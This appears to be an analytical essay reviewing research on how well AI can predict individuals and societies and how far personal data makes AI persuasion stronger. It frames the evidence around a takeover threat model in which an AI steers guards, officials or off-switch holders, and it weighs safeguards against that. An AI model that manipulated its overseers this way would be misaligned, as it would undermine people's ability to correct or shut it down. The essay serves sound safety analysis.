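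A listener has no starting belief m about a possibility they have never considered. In the LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist applies the model to persuasive AI but expects that listing all the relevant states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The model also gives no role to reasoning, since an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Real people can change their minds because of a new argument without learning any new facts. An AI that knew a great deal about the subject would have many such arguments, and some of them would be correct.

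The limit covers only persuasion by evidence. An AI that could pay people, threaten them or do their work for them could get them to act without changing their beliefs.

### What is left to measure

No theorem can settle what a particular AI would be able to do to a particular society. That depends partly on what actions are open to the AI, how many of them have real effects on the people who could stop it, whether and for how long those people can refuse to deal with it, and how much the AI can find out about people. Touchette and Lloyd's formula includes this last quantity as the mutual information between a model of people and what they go on to do, but its value can only be found by observation. However good the model is, the mutual information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about what people will do, and it is lower than that if part of what they do depends on things nobody can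 observe in advance.

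## How well human behaviour can be predicted

How well computers predict people depends mostly on what they try to predict. They may try to predict a person's traits, the person's next choice, a life outcome years ahead, or the course of a whole society, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a manager may know that an employee is anxious and generous, yet have no idea whether he will pick up the phone tonight, what he will earn in six years, or which party will then govern his country.

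### Traits and opinions

Computers could judge personality fairly well a decade ago. In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-question personality test and shared their Facebook Likes, the pages they had publicly endorsed. A simple statistical model predicted their scores from the Likes with an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Their friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49. The model needed about 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 to beat a friend and 300 to beat a spouse.

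Outperforming someone's friends is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the friends were limited to a test of only ten questions. The computer's correlation of 0.56 also leaves most of the variation in a trait unexplained. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of mutual information. That is 0.27 bits per trait for the computer and 0.20 for the friend, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

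Language models do not automatically predict someone's personality better after reading what that person has written. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did worst with people at the extremes, whom they often placed near the average. This weakness would matter to an AI trying to find the one guard in fifty who is unusually easy to sway. But these models are old and, unlike those of Youyou and colleagues, had not been trained on other people's scores.

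*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test so far. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and then answered, as if it were that person, questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger.

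| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On attitudes, the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between predicting someone's answers from their demographics and asking them again. A fraction of each interview provided most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, the model still matched 67.1% of the answers. An AI companion that listened to someone for years might therefore learn less about their opinions from the extra time than one would expect.

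A model could in principle exceed the 79.5% in the bottom row. Suppose a woman says yes to a question nine times in ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 90% of the time.

Other tests of "digital twins", AI models of particular people, have gone less well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one public set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of what people scored when retested. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then brought the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from privacy to luxury shopping. The twins scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for models given only demographics and 73.4% for models given no information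 about the person. Random answers scored 62.9% because the measure gives credit for near misses. The average correlation between twin and human was 0.20.

Park and colleagues repeated some of these checks with the newer model. When it was given only demographics, its answers agreed more with those of a generic simulated person than with the real person's. When it was given the interview and surveys, its answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and the generic person's 64%. So the twins' failure to pick out individuals was partly due to the models and data of the time. The two studies also used different questions, and a question about religion or family is closer to what people say in an interview than a question about an unfamiliar product.

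Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built AI personas of members of a survey panel and compared the personas' answers with those the members gave later. The personas matched the spread of answers in the group better than they matched individuals' answers, and did worst on subjective questions and rare views. Accurate predictions about groups are very useful to an advertiser or a political party, but of little use to an AI that needs one particular official to sign a form.

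### The next choice

People would stop or help an AI through their actions, so these matter more to the argument than their opinions. The right-hand column of the table above is discouraging for anyone hoping to manipulate people. Even with two hours of a person's life story, the model's predictions of what that person would do with money were no more accurate than guessing the group's average.

The simulations' weak performance in the games is probably a limit of current models. Participants' choices correlated at 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later, while the simulations reached only 0.45 to 0.57, so there was a pattern that the models missed. One reason is that the models overestimated how much people would favour their own earnings.

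A model can predict people better when it has enough examples of the right kind of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. In all but one experiment, Centaur beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for the task. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, against 57% for the specialised models, a gain of about 0.2 bits per choice.

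Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those it had trained on, including a test of logical reasoning. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a critique of Centaur, found that it did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data. The paper also distinguishes predicting, where Centaur is given each real choice before it predicts the next, from generating, where it has to build on its own earlier outputs. In a task where the rewards switched partway through, Centaur predicted people's choices well but did not generate humanlike behaviour. Binz and colleagues had reported that it did generate humanlike behaviour in three tasks. An AI would need to generate well to plan a long conversation in advance, but it would only need to predict well if it adjusted after every reply.

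Outside the laboratory, people have far more than two options. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours, and trained a model to predict what each person would do next. An AI judge found that 17.1% of the model's predictions matched well with what happened, and 26% did when the model was confident.

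In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one volunteer wear camera glasses for 795 hours over 126 days. They turned the video into written descriptions and used several models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict the volunteer's next action. With three guesses each, the leading models scored 0.32 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting that the volunteer would repeat the last action scored 0.19. When the leading models predicted the next ten actions, their scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.19.

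More history helped little in that study. The score for small actions peaked with a few minutes of context, and a system that could search months of records did no better overall. Meng and colleagues suggest that the models predicted a person who was studying would keep studying, while real people stop because something catches their eye. The written descriptions left out much of what the volunteer could see. A system with the live picture might do better, though it still could not predict an unexpected visitor at the door.

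The prediction most relevant to steering people is whether a given message will change a given person's mind. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction*, using a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes it. Shown one comment that won an award and one that did not, Llama 3.3 would rank the award-winning one higher about 65% of the time. Adding a profile drawn from the person's past posts raised this to 68%, but the profile did not improve GPT-4o mini's rankings. Both models are at least two generations old. These results don't show whether personal data makes messages more persuasive, which would have to be tested by experiments in which people receive the messages.

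### Lives, years ahead

Long-range forecasts of individual lives have been the least accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, run by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams of researchers used detailed records of more than 4,000 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) that the best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. These predictions were only slightly better than those of a model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

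Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using more than 15,000 pieces of information. The median R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, was 0.03. At that level, the typical error is only 1.5% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everybody. For 31% of outcomes, the models did no better than that guess.

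A few outcomes were much easier to predict. Predictions of whether the child's parents were still married had an R² of 0.63, and predictions of the child's height had an R² of 0.62. But a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height equally well. Adults were also more predictable than teenagers. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) similarly mentions that career forecasts were much less accurate for junior researchers than for senior ones. The officials who could shut an AI down are mostly middle-aged and well documented, so they may be easier to predict than these children were.

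There are several possible reasons for such poor results, and only some of them would apply to a superintelligence. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Statisticians split the error of a forecast into two parts:

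total error = learning error + irreducible error

Learning error comes from having too few examples or a poor method, and a better mind could reduce it. Irreducible error would remain even if somebody made perfect use of the data. For example, no analysis of a girl's records at age nine could reveal that she will be in a car crash at 14.

However, "irreducible" here means only that the error can't be reduced with that data. Cantrell and colleagues point to a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a huge government register, mainly because it included a question about whether people intended to have children. A superintelligence could also ask people about their intentions, and if it kept watching them, it would learn of the crash on the day it happened. These studies are therefore good evidence that nobody can predict a whole life from a fixed set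 of records, but weaker evidence about an AI that updates its records every day.

### Chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that some unpredictability may remain whatever anyone measures. In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a pinball machine, small uncertainties grow exponentially. There is always some uncertainty, because instruments have limited precision and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. After a certain time the uncertainty is as large as the thing being forecast, and no intelligence can forecast beyond that point by thinking harder.

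A simple calculation shows how severe the limit can be. Suppose errors double every two days. If a forecast starts with an error of e and becomes useless when the error reaches E, it lasts for

2 × log₂(E/e) days.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides e by 1,000, which extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days. Gaining another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. The benefit of better measurement therefore shrinks very quickly, even for a superintelligence with a sensor in every street.

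Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast, but present-day forecasters can still be a long way from that limit. A poor forecast therefore doesn't show that we have reached it. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The extra day came from a better model. If errors doubled every two days, gaining that day through better measurements alone would have required starting errors about 30% smaller.

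The argument is weakest where it moves from weather to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether chaos in neurons spreads to the whole brain and changes what people do. They think it likely that some important aspects of behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But plenty of behaviour can be predicted without measuring anyone's neurons, such as that most people will go to work on Monday.

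Even where chaos makes a particular event impossible to forecast, averages can be easy to predict, much as climate is easier to predict than next month's weather. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems. An AI might know that three in a hundred employees will click on a fraudulent link without knowing which three, and that would be enough for an attacker to get in.

### Steering without a long forecast

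Commenters on the post objected that intelligence is for getting results, which seldom requires a long forecast. A good pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but she keeps it where her flippers can reach it and corrects its path each time it comes back.

In the example above, errors double every two days. If a controller observes the system every two days and halves the error each time, errors don't build up, and it can keep control for years by forecasting only two days ahead. Halving the error takes one bit of information, so under Touchette and Lloyd's limit the controller needs one bit every two days. An AI that talks to someone every morning gets far more than one bit about them, though much of it may be irrelevant.

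Another commenter pointed out that a plan can avoid depending on whatever is unpredictable. Someone who wants to stay dry on a Saturday three months away can book a hall instead of forecasting the rain. Similarly, an AI that wanted a law passed could prepare an argument for each possible election result without predicting the winner. One commenter argued that chaos helps the controller, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

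Such a push works only if the controller knows the system extremely well, and it works badly if somebody pushes back. As another commenter replied, people can correct for the AI's interference if they react faster than it does, and they can base decisions on randomness that it can neither see nor influence, like the player with a die under a cup.

An AI that steers a person by repeated correction can no longer do so once contact stops. Suppose it has brought a man's state of mind to within 1% of what it wants, and he then goes to a cabin without a phone. If the error doubles every two days, it grows from 1% to 100% in 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13 days. Nobody has measured a doubling time for a human mind, so both the two days and the 13 are only an illustration. But the reasoning suggests that, as a practical safeguard, some of the people who control an off switch could spend long periods without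 any contact with the AI.

The commenter who proposed a nature retreat as a cure for the AI's influence said it would not work if the AI could move someone into a state that they keep returning to, as people return to a habit or a faith. A retreat also cannot undo what the person has already done, such as giving away a password.

### Whole societies

A society contains millions of people, each reacting to the others, and much of what they know has never been written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals and never exists in one place. It includes "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that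 people have it but could not put it into words. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it.

Hayek's planner had to wait for reports, whereas an AI could read the shipper's emails and follow the ships by satellite. So the problem of scattered knowledge he described was partly due to the limited data available in 1945. But some of this knowledge appears only when people have to choose. A shopkeeper may not know what she would do if rents doubled until they do. Millions of people may also be hiding their views from one another, as they were in eastern Europe before 1989. Hayek was writing about running an economy well, though, and an AI trying only to stop people from interfering would need much less knowledge. It could also read prices like anybody else.

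In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already do some tasks nearly as well as possible, because the remaining error is irreducible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

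AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. The main comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led and that parity was likely around November. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI became the first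 to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

The superforecasting company Good Judgment disputes the July result. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems were compared with people who were no longer taking part. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result does not have this problem, because people and AIs answered the same questions at the same time, but it comes from only one contest.

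Tacit knowledge has mattered less in forecasting than many expected. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen still thinks that language models lack the judgment people get from living, but has come to think that forecasting depends less on it. People often use judgment because they have no time for analysis. An AI can do in half an hour work that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

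The forecasting results therefore count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they don't clearly refute it, because matching the best people is not the same as greatly outperforming them. Market prices better support the idea of a low ceiling on accuracy. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants receive the current market price and could tie with it by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price and, after a correction for the number of entrants tested, none had beaten it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the price already reflects nearly everything that anyone can find out, even a superintelligence may have little to add on questions like these.

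Some traders appear to beat the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck could explain this. A gambler who starts with $35 in a fair market has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching $1.94 million, but The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* puts the American users of Kalshi and its rival Polymarket in the millions. A steady profit across many AI traders would be better evidence that predictions can be more accurate than market prices.

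Unlike the forecasters in these contests, a controller also has to predict what would happen if it acted, such as whether spreading a rumour about a minister would bring down the government. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates ordinary questions, where AI now equals or beats the best people, from conditional ones, such as "if A happens, how likely is B?" AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still behind the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough to predict the effect of an action, because A and B may have a common cause. For example, if governments tend to fall after rumours, the reason may be that rumours spread about governments that are already failing.

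Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, had argued in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022) that AI's advantage would be smallest in this kind of long-range planning. They say extra intelligence helps a lot in tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, such as writing code, but helps less over years because the world is chaotic and unpredictable. People can use AI tools for the short tasks and make the long-term decisions themselves, so an AI with its own long-term plans would have little advantage over a government or company with such tools.

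The pinball reply applies to this argument too, since an AI that is much better at every short task might get its way over years without planning years ahead. Barak and Edelman's other point holds up better: people can have forecasting tools too. Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government. Better forecasts give an AI an advantage over people only if it keeps them to itself, or if people's own tools are less capable than it is or are working on its behalf.

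## Experiments on whether knowing the person makes persuasion stronger

An AI that predicts people well gains power over them only if its predictions help it change what they think or do. Researchers can test part of this directly by giving an AI information about some of its listeners, chosen at random, and comparing how far their opinions move with how far the others' do. If premise 2 is right, personalisation (fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient) should make messages more persuasive.

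Personalisation helps only if people differ in what moves them and the persuader can tell them apart, so even a perfect judge of character might gain nothing from it. Suppose one argument for a new railway raises support by 10 points on a 100-point scale among commuters and by 6 among everyone else, and another argument does the reverse. If half the audience commutes, using either argument on everyone raises average support by 8 points, while giving each person the more effective one raises it by 10. But if one argument raises everyone's support by 10 points and the other raises it by 8, the persuader should use the first on the whole audience, and knowing who commutes doesn't help.

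### The largest test

The largest test so far is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured the effect of the conversations as the average difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group whom no AI had tried to persuade.

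The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they showed the model the person's starting score and explanation of it. In another, they trained the model on earlier conversations together with those answers and nine other facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated best for that person.

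Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation without personalisation moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Personalisation therefore probably has a real effect, but it made the conversations only about 5% more persuasive.

Other changes made more difference:

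| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Having a reward model choose the replies of leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a reward model choose the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

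The figure for computing power is a trend across models of different sizes. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. The trend was too weak to detect among commercial models, probably because companies differ in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in their post-training. A reward model also made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

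Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their average effect to 10.60 points, from 8.34 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the effect of knowing the person was about the same size as the difference associated with one and a half extra claims. The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, but it accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested.

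Models' claims were also less accurate in the settings where the models were more persuasive. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Models may simply get more claims wrong when they make a lot of them.

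Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective settings could shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Such an AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them were false.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views. To maintain the full shift, an AI would have to keep talking to them, as companion apps already do.

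### Why other studies report larger effects

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reported a result that sounds much larger, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who lacked them.

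That comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds the facts. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with and without them, which was 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally called this statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they corrected a calculation error, which changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say this comparison cannot establish whether personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

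An effect also looks bigger as a percentage increase in odds than as a change in percentage points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If someone has a 50% chance of reaching a certain level of agreement, a 48.7% increase in the odds raises that chance to about 60%. If the chance starts at 10%, the same increase raises it to only about 14%. Neither the change in odds nor the change in chance measures how many points the person moved on the agreement scale.

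Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, use a standard formula to convert an odds ratio into an effect size d, measured in standard deviations:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

Converted to standard deviations, the 81.2% increase is 0.33 and the 48.7% increase is 0.22. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.22 is about 5.5 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 11. The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found falls inside that range, so the two experiments' results are consistent. The smaller experiment had too few participants to distinguish a tiny effect from a large one.

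The same caution applies to *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others, which more than triples the odds. On average, they shifted 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale when the model had this data. That is equivalent to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 18.

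When Wei and colleagues removed the body data, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt the tone to it. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the data and the instruction, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without them. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive even without the body data. Giving the model another person's heart rate would have helped to separate these explanations.

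### What the personalised message competes with

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants. Early OpenAI models wrote phone adverts, sneaker adverts and speeches about climate change to suit particular personalities or moral values. Extraverts tended to prefer the phone advert written for extraverts, and people open to new experiences tended to prefer the one written for them, but adverts tailored to agreeableness had no such advantage. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities did not detectably weaken the effect.

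Several of these experiments, however, compared a message tailored to the person with one written for a different sort of person. An extravert might prefer the advert written for extraverts only because the other one, about quiet evenings alone, put them off. A good general advert might have worked just as well as the tailored one.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether personalised charity appeals raise more than generic ones, and whether wrongly personalised appeals raise less. In two experiments, about 1,300 Americans read appeals from six cancer charities and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some were personalised to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were wrongly personalised to suit the opposite kind of reader. In the first experiment, personalised appeals raised no more than generic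 ones, while wrongly personalised appeals raised less. In the second, personalised appeals drew 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones, a gain over generic appeals of about a quarter of a cent per appeal. The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing cannot explain why the results differed.

An AI that misreads its listener can be less persuasive than one that doesn't try to read them at all. A superintelligence would presumably misread people less often, so its greater knowledge would help it avoid this problem even if reading them correctly made it only slightly more persuasive.

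Personalisation can also seem to work when it doesn't if a study has no unpersonalised group for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an earlier series of experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, everyone's chatbot personalised its answers, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. The fourth added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues also lacked this comparison, but personalisation is unlikely to have helped much in their study, since GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did.

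Yazan and colleagues' own experiment found that tailoring could make an AI less persuasive. They told 407 people about a fictional city that had to decide how much to set aside for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget, and then GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In some conversations it explained its points through the person's job or hobbies, and in some it was warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each reduced GPT-5.4's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but using both worked about as well as using neither.

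The arguments were identical, so this experiment tested how a message is framed, not which arguments to use. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and analogies to somebody's hobby may have weakened the case about flooding. A superintelligence would probably use personal knowledge more skillfully, for example by working out which risk a listener cares about and leaving out the hobby.

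### What people say and what they do

The results also depend on what is measured. Matz and colleagues often asked people how effective an advert was, but someone can rate an advert highly without wanting the phone it sells. When each person saw only one message per topic, messages that fit the person better got higher ratings but did not significantly raise the amount people said they would pay for the phone or give to a politician. In an earlier version, where people saw several adverts, people one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts.

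In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, tailoring and warmth changed people's confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Whichever chatbot people used, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. So the chatbot had a lot of influence, but almost none of it depended on knowing anything about the person. However, the city was fictional, so the decisions put no one at risk of flooding.

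Premise 3 is about actions, such as a guard opening a door or a minister signing an order. Of these experiments, the charity study comes closest to measuring an action, which was giving away a few cents.

### Knowing the subject and knowing people

The results so far suggest that knowing the subject helps an AI persuade people more than knowing the person does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, asking the model for facts increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it personal information. Two instructions based on the psychology of persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences.

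AI is also unusually good at supplying facts quickly. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that this speed could make AI more persuasive than elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported such a result.

However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking the listener personal questions and tailoring messages both went with larger changes of opinion, while citing named sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with them. These are correlations, and a chatbot may ask more personal questions of people who are already warming to it. Still, they are a reason not to treat the advantage of facts as settled.

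Knowledge of people in general may also matter more than knowledge of one person. The reward model that added 2.32 points to open models' persuasive effect had learned from thousands of conversations which replies tend to change minds. With it, the models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from something else the reward model had learned about what persuades people. A superintelligence could learn far more about this without information about any individual.

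An AI without a file can still learn about its listener from their replies. Salvi and colleagues cite work showing that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and part of that difference may have come from adjusting to the listener, though a conversation also leaves room for more claims. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a file adds to a conversation, which is less than everything an AI might gain from knowing its listener.

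By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, a law that kept personal data away from chatbots would reduce a persuasive effect of about nine points by less than half a point. Checking claims might protect people better, because a fact-checker can look up a figure on housing costs more easily than discover that the chatbot chose it because the listener is going through a divorce. But a chatbot could still mislead people by carefully selecting true facts.

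### What years of conversation might add

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that none of these experiments gave an AI much knowledge of anybody. Six survey answers reveal far less about someone than years of conversations about their work, illnesses and family quarrels would. Research on the subject is also new, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised an AI's messages. The models were also weak by current standards, since even the newest in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments dates from early 2025.

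*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier experiment, found that GPT-4's targeted political messages were no more persuasive than its untargeted ones, even when it used more personal attributes. Two possible explanations in the paper, among others, are that the most persuasive argument for a policy is much the same for everyone, and that GPT-4 misjudged what particular groups believe. A superintelligence could correct those misjudgments, but if the same argument works best on everyone, it would gain little from knowing each listener. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) expect future work to find benefits from personalisation and suggest that their own null result may be a lower bound on those benefits.

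Some evidence suggests that older models could not use the personal information they were given. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile, it added the traits together instead of combining them into one picture, so the researchers gave it a single trait per person. Park and colleagues used Reddit histories to predict what would persuade people, and got better results by training one system to search for the relevant posts and another to summarise them. *MERIT* (2026) goes further, with an insurance-selling agent that records, for each customer persona, what happened in each year's conversation, which kinds of argument worked and how the customer negotiated.

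More history may still bring quickly diminishing returns, as longer interviews did when models predicted people's survey answers.

*Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, comes closest to testing long acquaintance, though it lasted only five days. 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's to a summary of a long survey, and the third's to neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, so time spent with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

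On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with a memory had instructions to personalise but no stored information about the user yet, so at least in that group, such information could not have caused the reluctance.

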